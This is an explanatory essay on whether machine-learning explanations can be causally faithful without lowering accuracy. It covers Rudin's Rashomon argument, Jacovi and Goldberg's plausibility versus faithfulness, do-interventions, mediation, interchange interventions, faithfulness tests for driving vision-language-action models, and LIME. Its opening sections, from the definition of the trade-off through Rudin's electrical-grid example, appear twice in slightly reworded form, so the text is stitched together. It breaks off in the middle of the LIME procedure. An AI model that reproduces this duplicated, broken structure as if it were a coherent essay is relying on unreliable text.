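# Can a model's explanations be causally faithful without costing it performance?

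## What is the supposed trade-off between explanation and performance?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to make models' outputs understandable to the people who use them. Many researchers in the field assume that the most accurate models are also the hardest to explain, so choosing a model that people can follow means accepting worse predictions. Others hold that the loss in accuracy is small and often zero.

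A program that steers a car might take in images from a camera behind the windscreen and output a steering angle. With each angle, it might display a heat map over the image, bright on the lane markings and the car ahead and dark on the sky. A passenger would take the bright regions as the reason the car turned. If erasing the lane markings from the image left the angle unchanged, the map would have misled the passenger about them. The part of the program that produces the map could also make the steering worse. Testing this requires building the program again without that part and comparing the steering. Kim and Canny (2017) built and tested a system of this kind in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*.

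The steering program is a trained model, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. A computer sets those numbers by working through examples, in this case recordings of people driving. A training loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the recorded answers, and training changes the numbers a little at a time to reduce this loss. Most of the models in dispute are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before and passes on a result. Large networks have billions of weights, none of them chosen by a person.

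Attention is a component that assigns a weight to each part of the input and scales what later layers receive from that part by its weight. Plotting the weights over an input image produces a heat map. A language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text so far. It can generate an explanation of its output as a sentence.

### Explanations added afterwards and models readable by design

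A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a finished model, which plays no part in producing the model's output. One common procedure varies the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula serves as the explanation.

A model is interpretable by design when its own computation passes through parts that a person can read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the prisoner is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. These rules are the whole model, so anyone who reads them has read its computation. The steering network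 with its heat map is only partly interpretable by design, because its attention weights take part in the computation but the layers on either side of them are opaque.

Post hoc methods don't change the model, so they cannot lower its accuracy. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Improving Explanations* and add that some of these methods may be less faithful because they explain the model through a stand-in. The dispute about accuracy is therefore mostly about models that are interpretable by design, while the concern about post hoc explanations is whether they are faithful.

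Rudin thinks explanations of a model cannot be entirely true. If an explanation matched everything the original model computes, she argues, it would equal that model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. This objection is strong against an explanation that is supposed to stand in for the whole model, but weaker against one that makes a narrower claim. For example, "This steering angle depended on the lane markings" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything else the network did.

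### Why a convincing explanation can be false

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that much of the earlier literature conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. The stricter notion of causal faithfulness requires the explanation to name factors on which the output depends. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change the named factor, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

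An explanation can easily be persuasive without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then attaches similar explanations to another model's decisions. Its training loss rewards text that resembles what a person would have written, but doesn't compare that text with the other model's computation. The generator can therefore learn to produce very persuasive explanations without any information about why the other model made its decisions.

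An explanation can accurately imitate a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model computes them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never receives a person's race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, someone could fit a second model that uses race and reproduces most of the predictions. The resulting explanation, that the original model predicts rearrest because the person is black, would be false, since changing only the recorded race would not change that model's prediction.

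Users may not notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. The highlights help users do better at their task because the nicer-looking ones go with correct answers, but they have no connection to the model's reasons. So neither users' approval nor their improved performance is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human judgement of explanation quality from tests of faithfulness, arguing that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

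They apply the same standard to models that are supposedly interpretable by design: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." Attention is the obvious example. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020), which concerns a later driving network, says that the regions attention retains "potentially have a causal effect on the output". A high attention weight means that the later layers received the signal from a region, but they may not have used it.

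### The claim and its denial

The best-known statement of the trade-off comes from DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, which started a programme on explainable AI in 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes an apparent "inherent tension" between performance and explainability, with deep neural networks among the most accurate models and decision trees among the most explainable. Gunning and Aha call their famous chart of this tension notional, and Rudin objects that it isn't based on data and that its axes have no units.

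A much better argument for the claim needs no chart. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat the demand for readability as a restriction on which functions training may select. Let H be the set of all functions available, and H_I the subset that people judge readable, by whatever standard they like. Let R(h) be the probability that function h misclassifies a new example. Then

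min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I.

Readable models are a subset of all models, so by definition the best readable model cannot outperform the best model overall. If a task requires a function that no readable model can express, readable models will make some error however much data they are trained on.

The size of the gap remains open, as does whether training finds the best function at all. Because training uses a finite sample, Dziugaite and colleagues split a learned model's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best function in the set, and estimation error, which is the additional error from having picked a worse one. Restricting the choice to readable functions can't lower the approximation error, but it may lower the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit accidents of the sample. With abundant data, the estimation error is small either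 way, so any loss in performance comes from what the readable functions can't express. With moderate data, the lower estimation error can offset the higher approximation error, and the readable model may even perform better. The analysis assumes that the readable set was chosen without looking at the training data.

Rudin disputes the size of the gap. She argues that many different functions often reach nearly the same accuracy on a finite dataset, and she calls these functions the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one function that people can read and that is about as accurate as the best. The two arguments are compatible, since both minima in the inequality may be almost equal. Her evidence is that quite different algorithms often score alike on the same data, and she presents the conclusion as a conjecture ("I suspect this happens often in practice").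 She is most confident about structured data whose columns, unlike the pixels of a camera image, already mean something, such as age or number of arrests.

Rudin also draws a practical argument from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Her team found mistakes in the data by reading the models, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did. This doesn't give me a reason to prefer the readable model as the final product, because a team could use it to clean the data and then train an opaque model on the result. However, Rudin reports that the most accurate predictors her team found were sparse and readable.

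## What is the supposed trade-off between explanation and performance?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the outputs of models understandable to the people who use them. Many researchers in the field assume that the most accurate models are also the hardest to explain, so choosing a model that people can follow means accepting worse predictions. Others hold that the loss in accuracy is small and often zero.

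Consider a program that takes in images from a camera behind a car's windscreen and outputs a steering angle. With each angle, it displays a heat map over the image, bright on the lane markings and the car ahead and dark on the sky. A passenger will assume the car turned because of what is in the bright regions. But if someone erased the lane markings from the image and the angle stayed the same, the map would have misled the passenger about them, however sensible it looked. The part of the program that produces the map could also make the steering worse, which can be tested by building the program again without that part. Kim and Canny (2017) built and tested a system of this kind in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*.

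The steering program is a trained model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers that a computer sets using examples, in this case recordings of people driving. A training loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the recorded answers, and training changes the numbers a little at a time to reduce the loss. Most of the models in dispute are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer before and passes on a result. The weights are among the numbers that training adjusts, and large networks have billions of them, none chosen by a person.

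Attention is a component that gives each part of the input a weight and scales what it passes to later layers by that weight. When the input is an image, plotting the weights over it produces a heat map. A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from what precedes it. It can give its reason as a sentence.

### Explanations added afterwards and models readable by design

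A post hoc explanation comes from a procedure run on a finished model that plays no part in producing the model's output. One common procedure varies the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results to serve as the explanation.

A model is interpretable by design when its computation passes through parts that a person can read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. These rules are the whole model, so anyone who reads them has read its computation. The steering network with its heat map is only partly interpretable by design, because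 its attention weights take part in the computation but the layers before and after them are opaque.

A post hoc method doesn't change the model, so it cannot lower its accuracy. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Improving Explanations* and add that some post hoc methods may be less faithful because they explain the model through a stand-in. The concern with post hoc methods is therefore whether their explanations are faithful, and the dispute about accuracy is mostly about models that are interpretable by design.

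Rudin argues that an explanation of a model cannot be entirely true, because one that matched everything the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%, and the user does not know which cases those are. This is a strong objection to explanations that people use in place of the whole model, but a weaker one to explanations that claim less. For example, "This steering angle depended on the lane markings" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything else the network did.

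### Why a convincing explanation can be false

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that many earlier authors conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Causal faithfulness makes this testable by requiring the explanation to name factors that the output depends on. An experimenter can then change a named factor, hold everything else fixed, and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

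An explanation can easily become very persuasive without becoming any more accurate about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe, for example, a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then attaches similar ones to a model's decisions. Its training loss rewards text that resembles what a person would have written, but doesn't measure whether the text matches the computation behind the decision.

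An explanation that accurately imitates a model's outputs can still misdescribe its computation. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never receives a person's race. Because both inputs correlate with race in the data, someone could fit a second model that uses race and reproduces most of the predictions. The resulting explanation, that the model predicts arrest because the person is black, would forecast the outputs fairly well. But it would be false, because changing only the recorded race would not change the model's prediction.

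Neither users' approval of an explanation nor their improved performance with it is evidence that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users do better at their task because nicer-looking highlights accompany correct answers, yet the highlights have no connection to the model's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg would also exclude human judgements of explanation quality from tests of faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

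They hold supposedly readable models to the same standard: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." This applies most obviously to attention. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020), which concerns another driving network, says the regions that attention retains "potentially have a causal effect on the output". A high attention weight means that the later layers received a region's signal, but they may not have used it.

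### The claim and its denial

The best-known statement of the trade-off comes from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which started a programme on explainable AI in 2017. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha (2019) describe an apparent "inherent tension" between performance and explainability, with deep neural networks the most accurate and decision trees the most explainable. They call their chart of this trade-off notional, and Rudin objects that it isn't based on data and that its axes have no units.

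A much better argument for the claim needs no chart. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat the demand for readability as a restriction on which functions training may select. Let H be the set of all functions available, and H_I the subset that people judge readable, by whatever standard they like. Let R(h) be the probability that function h misclassifies a new example. Then

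min R(h) over H ≤ min R(h) over H_I.

Readable models are a subset of all models, so the best readable model cannot outperform the best model overall. This follows from the meaning of "subset", so no experiment could overturn it. If a task requires a function that no readable model can express, readable models will have some error that no amount of data can remove.

The inequality doesn't establish how large the gap is or whether training finds the best function. Because training uses a finite sample, Dziugaite and colleagues split a learned model's error into the error of the best function in the set (approximation error) and the additional error from having picked a worse one (estimation error). Restricting the choice to readable functions can only raise the approximation error or leave it unchanged. It may lower the estimation error, because a smaller set offers fewer ways to fit chance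 patterns in the sample. With abundant data, the estimation error is small either way, so the readable model is worse by about as much as the approximation error rises. With moderate data, the drop in estimation error can offset that rise, and the readable model may even perform better.

Rudin denies only that the gap is large. She argues that many different functions can reach nearly the same accuracy on a finite dataset, and she calls these functions the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one function that people can understand and that is about as accurate as the best. The inequality still holds, but its two sides may be almost equal. Her evidence is that quite different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data, and she offers the conclusion as a conjecture. She is most confident about structured data whose columns already mean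 something, such as age or number of arrests, unlike the pixels in a camera image.

She also draws a practical argument from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements. This is a good reason to build a readable model during a project, but a weaker reason to deploy one, since a team could use it to clean the data and then train an opaque model on the result. However, Rudin reports that the most accurate predictors her team found were sparse, readable ones.

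Rossberg and colleagues (2026) still call the trade-off contentious. Researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, report that a more explainable model lost no accuracy on almost 70% of nearly 100 benchmark datasets, which supports the view that explainability often, but not always, comes without a loss of accuracy. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understood models for public policy. They found no direct trade-off, but they also found that the supposedly interpretable models were no easier to understand. This challenges both sides of the debate, which tend to judge a model's explainability by its type.

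### Four different costs

Most of this argument concerns accuracy on ordinary test cases, but that is only one of the things we can lose by making a model readable.

An interpretable model can take much more computation to find, even when it need not be less accurate. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of yes/no conditions that must all hold. People can read such a rule, but finding one that fits the data is intractable in general, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. Learning becomes feasible if the learner may instead output a long list of small "or" clauses that must all hold, which can express the same function. With 20 yes/no inputs there are 64,000 such clauses, and few people could follow a formula that used many of them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports a similar effect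 in practice, where a method for finding especially sparse decision trees took up to a hundred times as long as ordinary tree learning.

Some readable models work through concepts that people have named, and someone must label those concepts in the training examples. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), models that learn their concepts without labels are especially prone to lose performance, because they lack the information in the labels and need heavy constraints to keep the concepts readable. A readable model that is as accurate as an opaque one may therefore depend on many hours of human labelling, which is easy to overlook because it happens before training.

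Performance can drop on rare or shifted cases while the average barely changes. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compares readable rules for allocating donor kidneys with XGBoost, an opaque predictor that combines many decision trees. Where two readable models both certified a decision, the average cost of the rules' decisions was 4.8% higher than XGBoost's. Where only one did, the gap was 20.0% or 28.0%, depending on which model it was. These harder cases made up 14.2% of the test set but accounted for about two-thirds of the extra cost.

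A readable model can also perform better when conditions change. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed in the image, which describes the equipment rather than the patient's lungs. Such a network may score well until a hospital buys new machines. Rudin argues that a readable model would have exposed the flaw. The example illustrates how readability could help performance, but does not measure how often it does.

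### What a fair comparison needs

Measuring how much interpretability reduces performance means comparing an interpretable model with a baseline, so the result depends on the baseline chosen. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and blame interpretability for the result. The opposite mistake is just as easy. A new interpretable model may beat an old opaque one because it had more data or a larger network, and its builders may then report that interpretability did not reduce performance. Only a baseline with the same data, size and training effort, but without the interpretable part, isolates the effect of interpretability. Kim and Canny, for example, compared their steering network with one that had the same base network but no attention.

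Matching a baseline to the readable model takes some judgement. An attention component adds weights, so removing it also makes the network smaller. If only the readable model learns from concept labels, the extra information can hide a real loss in performance. A fairer baseline would also learn from the labels, without having to base its decisions on the concepts alone.

Comparing even a well-matched pair of models can mislead if each was trained only once. Dziugaite and colleagues treat a learned model's error as a random quantity because the training examples are a random draw. A neural network's error usually also depends on its random starting weights and the random order of the examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steering network has an average error of 2.50 degrees without its heat map and 2.56 with it, and that five training runs of each version vary with a standard deviation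 of 0.10. The standard error of the difference is then 0.10 × √(2/5), or about 0.06 degrees. The range within two standard errors of the measured difference runs from an improvement of about 0.07 degrees to a worsening of about 0.19, or nearly 8% of the baseline's error. The experiment would find no significant difference, but it couldn't rule out that the heat map makes the network less accurate. The range is usually even wider for rare cases, where there are fewer examples to average over.

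## When is an explanation causally faithful?

A causally faithful explanation names factors that the output depends on, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation leaves something out, so a researcher who looks long enough will find an input on which almost any explanation method fails. They think the field has spent too much effort on such counterexamples and that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions.

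They leave open how to measure the degree. The obvious way is to change the named factor and record how far the output moves.

### Setting a value instead of observing it

An invented driving model is small enough to work through by hand. A scene signal s is 1 if a pedestrian is in the road and 0 if the road is clear. The model's vision component computes v = s. Its text component writes a reason r, also equal to s, where 1 stands for "There is a pedestrian, so I will brake" and 0 for "The road is clear". The braking force is

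a = 0.9v + 0.1r.

With a pedestrian in the road, the reason r and the action, braking force, are both 1. On a clear road, both are 0. If an experimenter overwrites r with 0 while the pedestrian is still in view, so that the text reads "The road is clear", the braking force falls by only a tenth of its range, to 0.9. The written reason therefore has only a small effect on the braking, although a passenger who saw the two agree on every drive would naturally conclude that the car brakes because of what it has written.

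The usual notation for this is the do-operator, which marks a value that someone sets from outside (Pearl, 2013, *Direct and Indirect Effects*). P(a | r = 0) describes the actions on drives where the model itself wrote r = 0. The road was clear on all of them, so a is 0. P(a | do(r = 0)) describes the actions when someone sets r to 0 regardless of what the model would have written, and with a pedestrian in view a is 0.9. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines such an intervention as replacing a variable's function with a constant. Here r = s becomes r = 0, and the formulas for v and a stay the same.

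Watching unaltered drives could not have revealed the weights, because every rule of the form a = wv + (1 − w)r, with w between 0 and 1, produces the same actions on them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way. These rules are a counterexample to that assumption.

Setting w to 0 would make the action depend entirely on the written reason without changing the action on any ordinary drive, so faithfulness doesn't reduce performance in this model. It would if v contained useful information that r left out, such as the distance to the pedestrian.

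### Claims about inputs, internal parts and written reasons

The right intervention depends on what the explanation claims. "The car turned because of the lane markings" is a claim about the input, which an experimenter can test by editing the image. "The steering depends on these units, which detect lane markings" is a claim about an internal part of the model. To test this claim, the experimenter keeps the image unchanged and overwrites the units' values.

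Evidence that an explanation is right about how a model's inputs affect its output doesn't show that it is right about the model's internal parts. Geiger and colleagues make this point about LIME, a popular post hoc method that fits a simple formula to a model's outputs. LIME gives the same explanation for two networks that behave the same way but have different internal structures.

A written reason usually makes two causal claims. If a driving model writes "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", the text implies that the pedestrian affected the action and that the written reasoning did too. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) test these claims separately in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They erase the named object from the camera images to test the first claim and rewrite the text to test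 the second.

In the invented model, removing the pedestrian reduces the braking force from 1 to 0, so the written reason correctly identifies the cause. Rewriting the reason reduces the force only to 0.9, so the text itself had little to do with the braking. The first result may be all that an accident investigator needs, but someone who hopes to control the car by correcting its reasoning needs the second, which shows that such corrections would barely change the braking.

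### Necessity and sufficiency

A factor is necessary for an output if removing it changes the output. It is sufficient if keeping only that factor preserves the output. For explanations that highlight parts of an input, Jacovi and Goldberg describe two corresponding measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If f(x) is the model's score for its decision on input x, and R is the highlighted part, they can be written as

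comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone).

Faithful highlights have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, a sufficiency value near zero. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a score of 0.95 for "positive". The score drops to 0.40 if we delete the highlighted words, and to 0.90 if we keep only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.55, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05.

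The same tests work inside a network. A circuit is a small set of a network's units and connections that is enough to perform one task. To test whether a proposed circuit is sufficient, researchers remove, or ablate, every connection outside it and check whether the network still performs the task.

A factor can pass one of the tests and fail the other. The table below compares three rules the driving model could use to combine v and r. For each rule, the starting point is a drive with a pedestrian in view, where v, r and a are all 1.

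| Rule for the action | Fall in a when r is set to 0 | Value of a when v is set to 0 and r stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9v + 0.1r | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| the smaller of v and r | 1 | 0 |
| the larger of v and r | 0 | 1 |

If the car takes the smaller value, it brakes only when vision and text both call for it, so the reason is necessary but not sufficient. If it takes the larger value, either one is enough to make it brake, so the reason is sufficient but not necessary. Under the larger-value rule, an experimenter who only tried removing the reason would conclude that it does nothing, although it can stop the car by itself. Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests that erase parts of the input rely on the assumption that the parts contribute independently. This holds for the weighted sum but not for the other two rules.

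### Effects that pass through a mediator

A mediator is an intermediate quantity through which an input affects an output. In the invented model, the scene reaches the action through vision and also through the written reason. Mediation analysis treats the reason as the mediator, counts everything else as direct, and asks how much of the total effect each route carries. Let a(s, r) be the action when the scene is s and someone has set the reason to r. For a change from a clear road to a pedestrian, the weighted sum gives

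total effect = a(1, 1) − a(0, 0) = 1

direct effect = a(1, 0) − a(0, 0) = 0.9

mediated effect = a(0, 1) − a(0, 0) = 0.1.

The direct effect is the change in the model's output when the scene changes but the reason stays as it was for the clear road. Pearl illustrates it with discrimination law, where a court asks whether an employer would have made the same decision if the applicant had been of a different sex and everything else, including qualifications, had been the same. The mediated effect is the change in output when the scene stays the same but the reason is replaced with the one the model would have written for the other scene.

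The direct and mediated effects add up to the total effect in a linear model, but they may not in other models. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated with a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. If we hold the aspirin at the untreated level of zero, the drug has no direct effect. If aspirin alone does nothing, the mediated effect is also zero, even though treatment cures the patient. Holding the aspirin at some other dose would have shown that the drug matters. The smaller-value rule works the same way here, with the drug in place of vision and the aspirin in place of the written reason.

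Geiger and colleagues define the mediated effect as a(1, 1) − a(1, 0). They let the scene change and then put the mediator back to its old value. For the weighted sum, this gives the same result as Pearl's definition. For the smaller-value rule, Pearl's mediated effect is 0 and theirs is 1, while for the larger-value rule Pearl's is 1 and theirs is 0. Their definition corresponds to the removal test in the table, and Pearl's to the test that keeps only the reason. Unless the model is linear, a researcher who reports that "10% of the effect passes through the text" therefore has to state whether the scene was held at its old or new value.

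Medical researchers can rarely measure these quantities for an individual, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Measuring them in a neural network is easy, because an experimenter can run the network on the clear road, store the reason, then run it again with the pedestrian and replace the new reason with the stored one.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention copies an internal value from one run of a network into another. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that outputs the sum of three numbers. A researcher suspects that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result at some location L, and then adds the third. The network outputs 6 for the input (1, 2, 3), but any correct method of addition would produce the same output.

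To test the suspicion, the researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and copies what it stores at L, which should represent 9. The researcher then reruns the network on (1, 2, 3) with that copy at L. If the hypothesis is right, the output will be 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the rest of the network doesn't use what differs at L between the two runs. An output of 15 would suggest that L already held the sum of all three numbers. Ablating L would be less informative, since it can show that the network uses L but not what it uses L for.

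Interchange interventions also guard against the common mistake of treating correlation as causation. Researchers often train a small second model, called a probe, to read a quantity off a network's internal values, but a probe's success shows only that the values and the quantity are correlated. Geiger, Lu and colleagues construct a network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no causal role.

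They applied the method to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with several quantifiers, such as "every baker eats no bread". A network based on BERT, an early language model, was right on 88% of the test cases, and an older type of network was right on 46%. They then swapped internal values between runs and found that the BERT network partly followed the step-by-step logic used to build the dataset. They found no such structure in the older network.

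Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the network and the hypothesised algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents it as a measure of how closely an algorithm approximates a network's causal structure, which is the kind of graded measure Jacovi and Goldberg asked for. But it can make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose the hypothesis is that the invented car does whatever its written reason implies, and we test all four ways of pasting a reason from one of the two scenes into a run on either scene. In two of the four, the pasted reason is the one already there, so nothing changes and the hypothesis succeeds automatically. In the other two it fails. The accuracy is 50%, and it would still be 50% if the reason had no influence at all. Counting only the swaps for which the hypothesis predicts a different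 output is more informative.

According to Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper, researchers also have to choose how to compare two outputs, which interventions to try and how often, and how to summarise the results. An average can hide that an explanation always fails in one rare situation. Geiger and colleagues accept that some uses may need perfect faithfulness on certain inputs for safety, while a rougher match is enough elsewhere.

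### Why agreement does not establish faithfulness

A driving VLA, or vision-language-action model, takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a strict definition of faithfulness for such models. The text has K steps, z₁ to z_K. In their own system K is 3, with a description of the scene, a justification for the manoeuvre, and a decision such as "yield" or "turn right". If o is what the cameras observe and a is the trajectory, the model is mechanistically faithful if, for every step k and every replacement z_k′,

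p(a | do(z_k = z_k′), o, z₁, …, z_(k−1)) = E[p(a | z_K)],

where E averages over the later steps that the model writes after z_k′. Put in words, the model has to continue from the overwritten step and derive its trajectory from the final step alone. Neither the images nor the earlier text may affect the trajectory by another route. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even though the images suggested staying in lane.

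The invented model fails this test. After do(r = 0), the braking force is 0.9 with a pedestrian in view and 0 without one, so the scene still affects the action without going through the text. A model with a = 0.1v + 0.9r would also fail, even though its written reason mostly determines its action.

Taken literally, the condition is too strict for a useful driving model. The final step in Foutter and colleagues' system is a pair of labels from a fixed list, while the trajectory is a series of 24 points covering six seconds. A label such as "lane keeping" does not specify how the road bends, so a planner that worked from the labels alone would have to guess. This kind of faithfulness would therefore reduce performance. A more reasonable requirement would let the images supply the detail, as long as changing the stated decision changes the manoeuvre to match.

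Foutter and colleagues consider their condition impractical to optimise directly, because checking it takes controlled interventions on the text. They check for agreement instead. Each check R is 1 if two items are consistent in meaning and 0 if they are not, and the whole trace counts as consistent only if it passes all five:

F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a).

The last check compares the trajectory directly with the justification, in case the decision label matches the trajectory but the justification doesn't. According to their proposition, a mechanistically faithful model always has F = 1 if the checks are perfect. However, F = 1 does not guarantee that a model is mechanistically faithful.

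Agreement between the written reason and the action is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. If an explanation is faithful, the action is what the written reason r implies, whatever value an experimenter gives r. One possible value is the one the model would have written anyway, and setting r to that value changes nothing, so the action must also match the reason on ordinary drives. Agreement is not sufficient because the weighted sum in the invented model agrees with its reason on every drive, even though nine-tenths of the braking bypasses the text. With a = v, the text would have no influence and the agreement would still be perfect.

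Foutter and colleagues only sketch a proof, and one part of it needs more than their condition provides. A car with a = 1 − r satisfies the equation because its action depends only on the text, yet it accelerates towards pedestrians after writing that it will brake. They assume that each step follows from the previous one in meaning as well as in causation. Requiring the action to change *as the text implies*, rather than merely to change, fixes this.

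So when a model's stated reason disagrees with its action, that is good evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it is faithful. This limits what Foutter and colleagues can claim for the training method they build on these checks. They acknowledge that a fully consistent trace may still be a rationalisation.

### How the tests mislead

Intervening on a model tests an explanation better than observing the model does, but the intervention can also change the model's behavior for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Suppose an experimenter covers the lane markings in an image with a grey rectangle and a driving network's steering changes. The network may have relied on the markings, or it may have reacted to the rectangle because no training image had one on a road. Setting internal units to zero raises the same problem if they are rarely zero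 in normal use.

Researchers can replace a unit's value with its average, or with its value from a different input, instead of zero. The unit has produced a value from another input before, but the combination with the rest of the network can still be new. For example, a pedestrian in view never occurred together with the text "The road is clear" in the invented model's ordinary drives. Any test that separates two things that have always gone together must create such a combination, so it partly measures how the network behaves in unfamiliar conditions. Foutter and colleagues had this problem when they used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. None of the models they compared had trained on generated images, and the researchers treat the results only as a directional signal.

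An incomplete edit causes the opposite error, making a real cause look irrelevant. Manalu and colleagues point out that a shadow or reflection can still imply an erased object. They excluded scenes such as those where the red glare of a car's tail lights remained after the car was erased. A model that kept braking in such a scene might well have been responding to the car.

Backup pathways also hide real causes. Under the larger-value rule, setting either v or r to 0 changes nothing, but setting both to 0 releases the brakes. Ablating the parts one at a time would therefore suggest that neither causes the braking. Removing parts in pairs would expose this backup, but a network with 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs, and a backup may involve more than two parts. Testing whether each part is sufficient by itself helps when each pathway can fully replace the other. In general, finding no change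 after ablating a single part is weak evidence that the part has no influence.

Text brings a further difficulty, because a model that reads text can react to any change of wording, including one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase. Let D be a measure of the distance between two trajectories, a_self the trajectory that follows from the model's own text, and a_T the trajectory after an edit T. For each scene they compute

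d_T = D(a_T, a_self)

Δ_T = d_T − d_paraphrase.

If reversing the stated decision moves the car's end point by 0.5 metres and paraphrasing it moves the end point by 0.4 metres, Δ_T is only 0.1 metres. Without the paraphrase control, an experimenter would attribute the full 0.5 metres to the text's meaning.

The subtraction is a rough correction, since distances have no direction. Suppose the new meaning shifts the end point 0.3 metres to the side and the new wording shifts it 0.4 metres forward. The total displacement is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 metres, and subtracting the paraphrase's 0.4 leaves 0.1, a third of the true effect of meaning. The subtraction can also remove too little, because a paraphrase may stay closer to the original wording than a reversed decision does and so disturb the model less. Checking whether the trajectory moved in the direction the new text implies would help with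 both problems.

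## Can an explanation added after training be faithful at no cost?

A post hoc explanation takes computing time but doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, because it leaves the model unchanged. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) reports that explaining a prediction made by 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction of an image classifier took about ten minutes. The more serious problem is that the explanation may misdescribe the model, in ways that depend on the method.

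### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps work

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in that paper, approximates a model near a single input with a short weighted sum. For a photo that a classifier labels "bus", the procedure is:

1. Divide the photo into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make thousands of variants, each with a random set of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every variant and record its score for "bus".
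4. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original photo and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Select a handful of patches and fit a weighted sum of them to the recorded scores, so that variants close to the original count most.

The weights in the fitted sum are the explanation. A large positive weight means that the patch raised the score for "bus".

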